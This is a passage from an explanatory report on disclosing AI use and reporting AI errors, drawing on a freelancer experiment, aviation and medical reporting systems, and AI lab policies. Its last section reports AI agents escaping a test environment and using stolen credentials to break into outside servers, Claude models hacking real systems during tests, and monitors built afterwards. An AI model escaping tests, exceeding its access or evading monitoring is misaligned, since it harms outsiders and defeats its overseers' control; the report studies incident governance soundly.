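| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed with them | 64% | 56% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Correct in the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The right-hand column combines the second and third groups because the reassurance made no detectable difference. Some workers said it raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

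Almog explains the drop with a simple rule. A worker thinks that her own answer has a probability *p* of being right, and the AI is right with probability κ, here 0.85. If only accuracy counts, she should switch whenever *p* is below κ. If she also expects to lose λ for relying on the AI, measured in units of accuracy, switching is worth only κ − λ, so she switches when

*p* < κ − λ.

When some of the freelancers later scored one another, their marks implied a penalty λ of 0.36. A worker who expected that penalty would switch to the AI's answer only if her confidence in her own, *p*, was below 0.85 − 0.36 = 0.49. If she was 60% sure of her answer, she would keep it, although the AI was much more likely to be right.

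Making workers' reliance on the AI visible didn't make them better at spotting its mistakes either. Almog took the results of the first group and randomly cancelled 14% of their switches. This reduced the group's average gain from the AI from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the 20.3 points gained by the workers whose reliance was visible.

This is strong evidence because the workers had real money at stake and Almog had tried to reassure them, telling them all that the specialist had been instructed to pick whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI. But their fears were reasonable. Of the 93 workers who scored others, 69 clearly marked people down for relying on AI and only one clearly did the opposite. About 30% of the workers who were given a choice also asked Almog to leave their AI use out of their public feedback.

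The analyst may not lose accuracy as the freelancers did. No worker in the experiment was as accurate as the AI, so relying on it less was bound to hurt their accuracy. A chatbot that invents market figures should be trusted less, and an analyst who knew that her manager could see her questions might look up the number herself. She might also ask a chatbot on her phone, which the firm's log would not cover, an option the freelancers did not have.

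Logging can also lead people to inflate their AI use. At the Chinese medical-device company that fined employees for using its assistant too little, many padded their use with repeated or off-topic questions. In both cases people changed their behaviour to suit whoever was judging the record, so the record became a poorer guide to how they would otherwise have worked.

### Do lasting records of failure make people less candid?

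A log of AI use shows which tool a person used but not necessarily what went wrong. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, propose keeping a detailed record of failures as well. Their five-step method is called O-I-B-A-R, for open, is, but, action and result. Staff write down a rule, the conditions in which it works and a real case in which it failed. They then look for the fact that made the difference, act on the improved rule and record the result.

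For example, a company might tell its customer-service AI to show sympathy before offering a solution. A customer who keeps asking how much his refund will be might then get angrier with every sympathetic reply. The lesson is to find out whether a customer wants sympathy or just an answer, but the company can learn this only if somebody describes the failure honestly.

Li and Zhao point out that their own method could make people less honest. Copier technicians used to swap stories about difficult repairs outside the official manuals. If a company turns such stories into dated records with names attached, staff may leave out or tidy up the cases it most needs to learn from.

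Managers could then mistake missing reports for an absence of failures. Suppose each case has a probability *p* of revealing a new kind of failure. If *p* is 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 cases is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so managers who see none can be fairly confident that *p* is below 3%. But if staff report only one in five such failures, 100 cases without a report are consistent with a *p* as high as 15%. Li and Zhao call this "silence-induced false stability".

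Li and Zhao's paper is conceptual and contains no data on whether named records make people less candid. Almog's experiment shows that people change their behaviour when an evaluator can see a record of it, but his workers had no failures to report or hide. Companies also have a good reason to keep names, since somebody may need to ask the analyst exactly what she typed. Li and Zhao don't recommend anonymity for everyone. They ask whether a company needs the name in each case, who may read the original account, and whether the company keeps records for learning separate from records for discipline.

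### What should a disclosure say?

The analyst's manager would learn very little from "I used AI for this report." The analyst could write a more useful note explaining that a chatbot supplied the market-size figure and edited the text throughout, that she checked the growth rates against official statistics, and that she hasn't yet found a source for the €4 billion. The manager would then know where to look, and the analyst might find the error herself while writing the note.

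*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* supports recording the human part of the work too. It describes disclosure as one of several duties colleagues have to each other when they prepare, share and take responsibility for AI-supported work. It also cites research showing that human judgement nobody wrote down can't be reliably recovered from a record of what a system did. An automatic log would show that the chatbot gave the analyst a figure, but not whether she had checked it or why she believed it.

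Researchers want similar information from each other's disclosures. In Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey of 109 computer scientists, 71% expected a disclosure to include a statement of responsibility and 62% expected it to describe human oversight. Only 23% of the ICLR disclosures and 2% of the EMNLP ones included a statement of responsibility. Fewer than half wanted to know which AI model the authors had used, but a firm needs that detail to find other work with the same fault.

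Readers' preferences are also an unreliable guide to which tasks people should disclose. The computer scientists rated formatting references among the tasks that least needed disclosure, and Mohapatra and Pruthi would make disclosing it optional. But AI tools that completed and formatted citations produced the false references in Deloitte's report to the Australian government.

A similar problem affects the "disclosure ladder" proposed in the freelancer study. Under it, minor AI use needs no disclosure, so people wouldn't have to report every spelling check. Supportive use needs a short note, substantial use needs a summary of the process, and fully automated work may need approval in advance. But the analyst's false figure takes up one line of a long report, so a ladder based on AI's share of the work could excuse her from disclosing that she used AI for it. It would be safer to base disclosure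 on the consequences of an error in the AI's part.

A detailed disclosure can also reduce trust more than a brief one. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people short news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. The one-line version said an AI tool had largely generated the article. The detailed version listed the stages at which the tool had helped, said that human editors had reviewed the result, and gave an address for reporting errors. Only the detailed version lowered readers' trust and willingness to subscribe.

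More detailed disclosures also made readers check more. Readers could use tokens, which they believed were limited, to see an article's original source. They did this least often without a disclosure, more often with a one-line disclosure and most often with a detailed one. About two-thirds preferred the detailed version, and most of the others wanted a short line with more detail on request. Less trust and more checking would have been a good result for the analyst's client.

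However, the detailed statements also disclosed more AI use. For lightly edited articles, the one-line version mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process", while the detailed version also mentioned structuring and suggestions for fact-checking. Readers may have reacted to AI's larger role rather than to the length of the statement. The study also had only 40 participants, so the result needs to be replicated.

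### Who should see the record?

A firm has at least four choices.

| Who sees the record | What the firm can do with it | Main weakness | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever decides on pay or rehiring | Check the work and trace errors | Workers may avoid AI or use it elsewhere | Yes, Almog found lower reliance and accuracy |
| Only a reviewer with no say over pay | Check that piece of work for typical AI faults | The reviewer may still think less of the worker | Partly, for reviewers but not for workers |
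| A separate safety team | Trace errors and find other work with the same fault | Staff must believe that the team won't pass on names | No experiment on AI use |
| Nobody outside the system, except as pooled statistics | Compare error rates between tools | The firm can't find the faulty documents | Only indirectly |

Microsoft's code-review experiment suggests that giving a reviewer the record may achieve little without instructions on what to check. In scientific publishing, reviewers are also evaluators, and Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding disclosures of language help from them because these can reveal that an author isn't a native English speaker. A firm could do something similar by showing managers which figures came from a chatbot but not who had used one to fix their grammar.

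A safety team would be most useful after an error. If someone discovered the analyst's false figure, the team could search the log for other market figures from the same chatbot and ask the people who used them to check them, without naming those people to any manager. But correcting a report that the client already has would probably reveal the analyst's part in the error. Separating the safety team from managers therefore protects people better when they use AI routinely than when they make a mistake with it.

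Pooled statistics protect workers best but are the least helpful for fixing errors. In the hypothetical firm with 1,000 documents, they could show that 5% of the AI-assisted ones contained errors, but not which ones. But they offer little protection in small teams, since a manager who reads that two of his three analysts use a chatbot can probably guess who they are.

The first group in Almog's experiment gives some support for keeping the record from evaluators. The website had to record every switch to run the task, but the workers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, and they used the AI more and did better. But Almog didn't tell them that anyone else would look at their reliance, so the result doesn't show how workers would react if a safety team could see it.

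Adding a fourth group to the experiment would test whether moving the record away from the evaluator is enough. A separate quality team would see how much these workers relied on AI but have no say in whom to rehire, and the workers would know this. If they switched to the AI's answer about 30% of the time, as in the first group, firms could keep a detailed log without discouraging AI use. If they switched about 26% of the time, moving the record would not be enough. The researchers could also plant an error in the instructions and count how many workers in each group reported it.

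## Which methods from aviation, medicine and software could keep AI errors visible?

The best evidence comes from aviation. Reports of mistakes rose sharply after US and Danish authorities promised not to punish people for them, and fell when the authorities withdrew that protection or broke confidentiality. It is much harder to show whether flying became safer as a result. Hospitals also try to separate honest mistakes from reckless ones, and software companies hold reviews that blame nobody, but the evidence for these methods is weaker. None of the methods seems to have been properly tested on AI errors.

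### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air-traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

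The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, set up a reporting programme the next spring, but few people used it. In *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Eisenbraun (1980) explains that pilots distrusted the FAA, which also fines people and suspends their licences. In April 1976 the FAA therefore handed the programme to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone. Reports rose about tenfold, according to testimony Eisenbraun cites. The FAA seems to have offered to waive penalties even in its own programme, so much of the increase probably came from changing who received the reports. Pilots' and controllers' organisations also agreed to recommend the new system to their members.

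An earlier FAA scheme for reporting near collisions also promised immunity. The FAA withdrew the promise after about a year, and reports fell so far that it abandoned the scheme.

NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, would go through the following steps:

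1. He describes what happened on a form and puts his name and telephone number on a strip at the top.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with his name still on it.
3. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix it, such as an airport.
4. The analysts group reports of the same event and choose some for full analysis. They may telephone the pilot with questions.
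5. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot as proof that he reported. It keeps no copy.
6. NASA removes anything else that could identify him, adds the fully analysed accounts to a public database and destroys the originals.

### Does immunity protect careless pilots?

The FAA may not use an ASRS report, or anything it learns from one, to punish a pilot, except in cases of crimes or accidents. If it hears about his mistake from someone else, such as a controller, it can investigate and put a violation on his record, but it won't fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions. The violation must have been unintentional and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. He must have had no other violation on record in the previous five years. And he must prove, with the strip returned to him, that he reported the violation within ten days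 of committing it, or of when he knew or should have known about it.

In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish this protection. At the time, a single report protected everyone involved in an incident. Bond said this had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. He also said at least one airline was handing out blank forms and telling pilots to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. Defenders of the system replied that NASA had found a matching report for only 175 of about 3,300 FAA enquiries. Therefore, few of the pilots the FAA was pursuing were using reports to protect themselves, though the figure doesn't show how many careless pilots the FAA never heard about.

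The two sides compromised. The protection now covers only the person who files the report, and only if they have no recent violations. This seems a good answer to the objection that protection excuses carelessness. Pilots can admit an honest mistake without losing their licences, but filing reports won't protect them if they keep breaking the rules.

It is harder to tell how much harm ASRS has prevented, and NASA concedes in its anniversary newsletter that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, but some of the growth comes from online forms and from organisations that forward copies of their internal reports. The best evidence of its usefulness is the individual hazards it has helped to fix. In one case, controllers at Las Vegas had directed two pilots down to 3,500 feet in an area where the minimum safe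 altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures.

The number of reports is as poor a guide to safety in aviation as in hospitals. When reports to a different American programme fell, the organisation behind it said that flying might have become safer or fewer employees might be taking part, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025).

### Denmark's law for air-traffic controllers

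Reporting can drop sharply when confidentiality fails. In 1997, Denmark's freedom-of-information law forced its aviation regulator to disclose what people had reported. By 1998, reports had fallen to half their 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official at the regulator. Accident investigators had stopped passing extra information to the regulator, which may explain part of the fall. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) describes similar collapses in other confidential systems after court proceedings threatened to expose the people who had reported.

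In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television why controllers didn't report mistakes. Parliament responded with a law that took effect in August 2001. Aviation staff who don't report an incident can face a fine, but those who report within 72 hours get immunity from prosecution and discipline. The immunity doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, or drug or alcohol abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity is an offence. As SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains, an employer may still retrain controllers or take them off duty for safety, but not as a punishment.

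In the decision rule for reporting mistakes, the law lowers C, the blame for admitting a mistake, and raises F, the penalty for hiding one. If it cut C from 4 to 1 and raised F from 10 to 12, a controller would report whenever the chance of discovery was above 1/12 (about 0.08), instead of above 0.4.

Controllers at Naviair, which runs Danish air-traffic control, filed 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the first year after it, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). This well-known comparison exaggerates the change because controllers also had to start reporting many smaller problems. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, a fairer comparison, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil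 Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

Even a threefold rise is large, but immunity may not explain all of it. Reporting became compulsory at the same time, and Naviair briefed its controllers, let them report from any computer and set up a new department to investigate their reports.

The nearest thing to evidence of less harm is a fall in runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. Reports showed that incursions in Denmark mainly involved leisure pilots at one airport with a complicated layout, so the regulator began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Recorded incursions in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. The total number of reports stayed close to its 2002 level on average, so the fall is probably not just a general loss of interest in reporting.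 But the numbers are small, and Christensen gives none for similar pilots who missed the campaign.

### Slip, risky habit or recklessness?

Anyone who promises protection needs a way to decide who deserves it. The Global Aviation Information Network, a group of airlines, regulators and other aviation organisations, recommends judging people by the risk they knowingly took, not by how much harm resulted. When judging the analyst who used the chatbot, the manager should therefore ignore the fact that the €4 billion figure reached a client. A colleague who pasted in an unchecked figure that happened to be right took the same risk and should have the same conversation with the manager.

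The manager can then work through a set of questions adapted from a decision tree by the psychologist James Reason.

He first asks whether she meant to mislead the client, which she didn't. He then asks whether she knowingly broke a rule, and whether anyone could have followed it. If the firm requires staff to trace every chatbot figure to its source but gives them one day to write a four-day report, whoever set the deadline is largely at fault. If the firm has no such rule, he moves on to the *substitution test*, which asks whether a comparable person might have done the same. He should ask several other analysts this without telling them that the figure was false, since people who know the outcome tend to say they would have checked. Finally, he asks whether she has made similar mistakes before. If so, she may need training or a different task.

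Her answers could place her in any of three categories.

| What she did | Category | What the manager should do |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the figure for checking, then overlooked the mark | Slip | Don't punish her; make the report template flag figures without sources |
| Pasted it in unchecked, as most of the team do, without thinking about the risk | Risky habit | Coach her and the team, and allow time for checking |
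| Saw the same chatbot invent another figure that morning, and left this one in anyway | Recklessness | Consider discipline |

From what we know, the analyst belongs in the middle row. Under the guide, her conduct would count as negligent but would not be punished, because she didn't recognise the risk. This rule is generous, and the guide is not entirely consistent about it, since negligence is still a possible reason for blame in Reason's tree. The guide also includes a version of the tree by Patrick Hudson, another psychologist, in which managers share the responsibility when everyone breaks a rule.

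The manager is also a poor judge of this case because he read the report and sent it to the client without asking for a source. The guide advises organisations to choose in advance who will judge whether someone is to blame, and suggests a team drawn from safety, operations, management and human resources.

The manager may also be reacting to her use of a chatbot rather than to the missing check. He could ask how he would have judged her if she had copied the figure from an old handbook. It would be fair to judge the chatbot error somewhat more harshly, since people now know that chatbots invent figures and have more reason to check them. But if he would have forgiven the handbook error entirely, he is probably punishing her for using AI.

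Reason wrote in 2004 that only about 10% of the actions behind bad events seem to deserve blame, a rough impression from a few aviation organisations. If so, staff would be free to report the great majority. The evidence that separating blameworthy actions from other mistakes increases reporting is indirect. Denmark's law makes similar exceptions, and nurses in Cairo said they reported more errors after their head nurses took a course in just culture, but neither case isolates the effect of this separation or shows that it reduced harm.

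### Reviews without a culprit

After an outage, the software engineers who fixed it often write a *blameless post-mortem*, which examines what went wrong without assigning blame. They set out a timeline of when the fault began, who noticed it, and what each person knew and did, usually giving job roles instead of names. At a meeting, they ask why each decision seemed sensible at the time and what would have caught the fault sooner. The post-mortem ends with a list of repairs, each with an owner and a deadline, and the company circulates the document so other teams can learn from it. Etsy and Google helped popularise the practice in the 2010s.

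*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who run complex systems generally act in good faith on the information they have. Reviewers who started from that assumption in a post-mortem on the analyst's report would ask how a headline figure with no source got past two people. Perhaps the template had no column for sources, the manager read only for style, and the chatbot stated an invented figure as confidently as a real one. The company might then add the column and have the manager check the sources of the three most important figures before a report goes out.

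A post-mortem can't uncover a hidden error, because it starts only when somebody already knows about the error. It might encourage reporting indirectly if staff see that colleagues who admit mistakes come to no harm. Software firms also depend less on confessions because automatic monitors catch many faults, but a false market figure doesn't set off an alarm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

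Engineers recommend post-mortems mainly from experience, which is weak evidence that post-mortems increase error reporting or reduce outages. A company could test the effect on outages by counting how many had a cause that an earlier post-mortem identified.

### A reporting route for AI errors

A firm like the analyst's could build a reporting route from these parts, but it would need to treat an error caught in a draft differently from one that has reached a client. Confidentiality is much easier to defend in ASRS because its reports mostly concern events in which nobody was hurt.

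A small team with no say over pay or promotion should receive AI error reports. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, argues that aviation depends on keeping airlines, regulators and investigators separate, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports. A firm with a dozen employees can't create an independent team, so it would need an outside body, such as a trade association.

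This separation matters more for AI errors than for pilots' mistakes, because the FAA can promise not to fine a pilot, but a firm can't promise that a manager won't think an analyst is lazy for using AI. The only sure way to prevent that is to keep the analyst's name from the manager.

The error report form should record which AI tool and version the employee used, for what task, what she typed, what came back, how she caught the error, and who else has the work. It should leave out why she used AI and whether she had told anyone. NASA's form also leaves space for the whole story. Charles Billings, an architect of NASA's system, thought the insight lay in these accounts and not in counting events (quoted in Hooey, 2021, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*). *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents involving AI agents, recommends broad categories instead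 of narrative text to protect privacy. The firm can do both if the team keeps the full accounts to itself and circulates only the categories.

The firm should promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake that they report within ten days of discovering it. The promise should also cover any earlier silence about using AI, because otherwise it would exclude the people whose errors are hardest to find. Some managers will dislike forgiving people who broke a disclosure rule. The promise would not cover recklessness or deliberate deception.

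If the team deletes names from reports, as NASA does, it won't notice if one careless employee files report after report. Deleting them still seems better, because staff will trust the team less if it keeps names, and managers can spot poor work by ordinary checking and deal with it on that evidence.

Naviair's investigators contact air traffic controllers when they receive a report and again when they finish analysing it, and they have at most ten weeks to investigate. Controllers also get safety briefings twice a year. The firm could send everyone a monthly page of cases, with advice such as "don't use this tool for market sizes". Feedback is especially important for near misses, because a penalty for silence has almost no effect on people who have already fixed the error.

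Sidhu and colleagues say that AI, unlike older high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for counting near misses. A firm could ask each employee to record every chatbot error they correct on one randomly chosen day a month, instead of expecting them to report every error they correct. Suppose 200 employees do this in a month with 20 working days. Their records would cover one in 20 of the firm's working days, so if they record 60 errors, the firm can estimate that staff corrected about 1,200 that month. If the ordinary form brought in only 15 reports, it would be capturing about 1% of near misses. The records should also show whether the author, a reviewer or the client caught each error. A growing share caught by clients would be a bad sign even if the total were falling.

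Most of this route is untested for AI.

| Part | Where it comes from | Tested for AI errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent team receives reports | NASA | Untested; freelancers in one experiment relied on AI more when their evaluator couldn't see it, but they had no errors to report |
| Form with specific questions | NASA | Partly; a form with step-by-step questions drew fuller statements of AI use from 31 authors, but it didn't cover errors |
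| Protection for honest mistakes and earlier silence | FAA and Denmark | Untested |
| Personal reply and regular digest | Naviair and NASA | Untested |
| Near misses counted on sample days | Ordinary survey sampling | Untested |
| Alerts to the tool's supplier | NASA | Untested |

### When somebody has suffered harm

The client who received the €4 billion figure has a right to know that it is wrong, and the firm must tell him even if this reveals who wrote it. He can also expect an explanation and perhaps some of his money back. The firm sold him the report and can provide all of this, so he can still hold it responsible if the analyst is protected from discipline.

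Confidential reporting schemes shouldn't cover serious injuries. If a patient dies because a doctor trusted a dose suggested by a chatbot, the family can reasonably expect a named person to answer for it. The American and Danish systems both exclude accidents from their protection. An AI reporting team should likewise pass cases of serious harm to an open investigation, and should tell staff so before they report anything. This may discourage some reports of the worst errors, but those are the errors other people are most likely to discover.

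Reports are harder to keep confidential in court. Denmark's parliament could make reports secret by law, and American regulations bind the FAA, but a company's promise binds only the company, so a client who sues may be able to demand its error reports. The company can reduce this risk by deleting names on a fixed schedule once the team has finished its questions. It would have to stop deleting as soon as a lawsuit seemed likely, because destroying evidence at that point can itself be an offence. Staff need to know about this limit on confidentiality, since the fall in Danish reports after 1997 suggests how quickly people stop reporting once somebody breaks it.

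### One fault in thousands of offices

More reports are useful only if somebody can deal with them. Louch and colleagues describe a complaint that English hospitals "collect too much and do too little" with incident reports. One hospital department in their review avoided this by investigating its 73 incidents at different depths. Six had a full investigation, 12 a shorter one and two a structured review, and the head of the service examined the other 53.

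AI errors should be easier to sort because many will be repeats of the same error. A pilot's mistake usually belongs to one flight, but a chatbot that invents market figures for one analyst will probably do the same for others. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether such repeated failures count as one incident or many. The team could record both numbers. If 30 employees report invented market sizes from the same tool, the team has one fault to investigate and a count of 30 to help judge its urgency.

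The supplier must hear about the fault too, because only the supplier can change the model. NASA similarly can't repair a runway and has to alert whoever can. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and sent out 36 alerts. An AI team could be similarly selective, sending the supplier the model version, the question and the false answer, without the client's details.

If each firm reported only to its own supplier, other firms using the same model might learn nothing, as happened with the warning before the Dulles crash. They would need a shared body to receive reports, as airlines have in NASA. The existing options don't fit the analyst's case very well. *FLARE-AI* (2026), an audit of reporting forms, describes several, including one for attacks on AI systems, one that rewards people who find flaws in them, and the AI Incident Database, which gathers incidents that have appeared in the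 news. A false figure that an analyst corrects in a draft is unlikely to make the news.

AI errors are easier to retest than aviation incidents. Investigators can't repeat a flight, but a reporting team can ask the chatbot the analyst's question a hundred times and count how often it invents a figure. The team can repeat the test after each update, since an update may fix the fault or bring it back, and withdraw its advice about the tool once the fault is gone.

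## What do AI laboratories and governments do about reporting AI failures?

Some leading laboratories let staff report safety problems anonymously, and the EU and California require AI developers to report the most serious failures. But these arrangements mostly concern the companies that make AI, and they give almost no protection to an ordinary worker who admits a mistake made using a chatbot.

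### Why public reports start inside the company

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the only engineer who noticed the incident keeps quiet, the staff who report to the state won't know about it. Suppose a laboratory's employees notice 100 failures and tell their managers about half of them, and the managers tell the reporting staff about half of those. Even a law that made the company disclose every failure the reporting staff knew about would reveal only 25.

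Raising concerns inside a company may not be enough, though. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter about the case from 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives. According to the letter, which relies on reporting by The New York Times, two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that slowing the tests down would delay the models' release. The lawmakers complain that OpenAI did not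 mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter on 31 August.

OpenAI has since run new monitors on a replay of the break-in, and they raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what to look for, so the same monitors might have done worse at the time. Still, the replay suggests that the two employees' warning had merit. Ignoring such a warning can also discourage people from raising the next one, much as a lack of feedback discourages error reporting in hospitals.

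### What laboratories promise their staff

Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. Four (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the Emirati company G42) clearly describe a way for staff to raise concerns. Microsoft and Magic, a smaller developer, mention one only vaguely, and the other five, including Google DeepMind and Meta, don't mention one. Those five may have internal channels that their public policies leave out.

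Anthropic's staff have three main ways to report safety concerns, including an anonymous channel for possible violations of the company's safety commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out those commitments, promises to protect people from retaliation if they report violations. xAI's staff can anonymously report that the company isn't following its risk policy.

A ban on retaliation protects employees for reporting a mistake, but it doesn't necessarily protect them from discipline for making it. Suppose an Anthropic engineer accidentally connects a model to the open internet during a test that should have kept it isolated. She can report anonymously that the test broke the company's rules, and nobody may punish her for doing so. But if only three people worked on the test, colleagues may well work out that she set it up, and the ban doesn't clearly stop the company from disciplining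 her for that.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies that would receive such reports. They used 65 criteria, borrowed partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

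These scores cover whole frameworks, not reporting channels, but some of the criteria matter to anyone deciding whether to report a problem. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and only Anthropic, at 75%, described such a role in detail. Seven of the 12 companies also scored 0% for involving internal auditors, who could check how managers had handled a report. Without a risk executive or internal auditors, a worried employee may have to report to the same managers who want to release the model.

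Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's documents may not reflect what it does, and a good framework can't show whether staff trust it. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, so employees may not be able to rely on earlier promises.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public in October 2026. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly explain what they had done.

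According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation.

The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to their open letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the letter, in which the researchers warned that messages about the firings had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also urged OpenAI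 to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, since details of how its models escaped could help someone attack the company. Disappearing messages would make it harder to check what the researchers had shared. But the researchers could equally have used that setting for ordinary privacy, and outsiders can't tell from the public statements which account is right.

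An OpenAI employee knows that three colleagues who dealt with outside safety groups lost their jobs, but she doesn't know exactly which rule they broke. Unless OpenAI makes the limits clear internally, her safest course is to say less to outsiders, including things she is allowed to say. OpenAI could reduce this fear, whether or not the dismissals were fair, by publicly describing the forbidden conduct without revealing the secrets themselves.

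This fear is unconfirmed, because there is no public count of the concerns staff raised before and after the firings, and even a fall in the count could have other causes. The case is relevant to blame, and to how far a company will keep its promises to people who speak up if it believes they have broken another rule. It is not evidence about the penalty for using AI, because nobody accused the researchers of being lazy.

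### Does candour cost companies too?

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

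The European Commission then sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for information. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only asked questions and was assessing the answers. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

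The companies partly brought this on themselves by being open, which loosely resembles the penalty individuals face for disclosing AI use. But an analyst who says she used a chatbot may have done nothing wrong, while Anthropic and OpenAI admitted that their models had hacked other organisations, which is a good reason to trust a company less. To find a penalty for openness itself, researchers would have to ask people to judge the same break-in, telling half that the company had announced it and half that a journalist had uncovered it.

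The regulator has a strong case for asking questions, because the break-ins affected outsiders who had not agreed to take part in any test. A company that writes its own account also chooses what goes into it. The lawmakers complained, for example, about the warnings that OpenAI left out of its August reply. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office, which enforces the Act for the Commission, judged them insufficient.

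Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the first requests went to makers of the most advanced models around the world. If so, the requests were not just a response to the two companies' openness. They cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes her saying that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

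The worry that investigations discourage companies from disclosing failures is strongest if the law doesn't cover the conduct. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers think this exemption covers laboratory tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the Act's reach as an open question. If the lawyers are right, the companies will have spent months under investigation for conduct the Act doesn't regulate, and their competitors may decide to publish less.

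A company's financial incentive to report a failure depends largely on whether the Commission imposes smaller fines on companies that come forward than on those it catches. Suppose a company with €10 billion in yearly sales expects to pay €60 million on average if it discloses a break-in, and the maximum of €300 million if the Commission discovers one that it hid. Disclosure is cheaper when the chance of discovery is above one in five. If the fine would be €300 million either way, hiding the break-in is cheaper unless discovery is certain.

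The EU AI Act could do more to encourage companies to report their own violations. For most fines, it requires authorities to consider whether the company reported the violation itself. The separate article on fines for makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, doesn't list that factor. The European Commission could fill this gap by announcing in advance how much it would reduce a fine for a prompt and complete report.

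Even without such a discount, a break-in is hard to hide, because the victim has its own records and may trace the attack. A model's failed attempt to leave its test environment is much easier to keep secret. If enforcement deters openness, companies will probably stop reporting these near misses first, just as nurses often don't report theirs.

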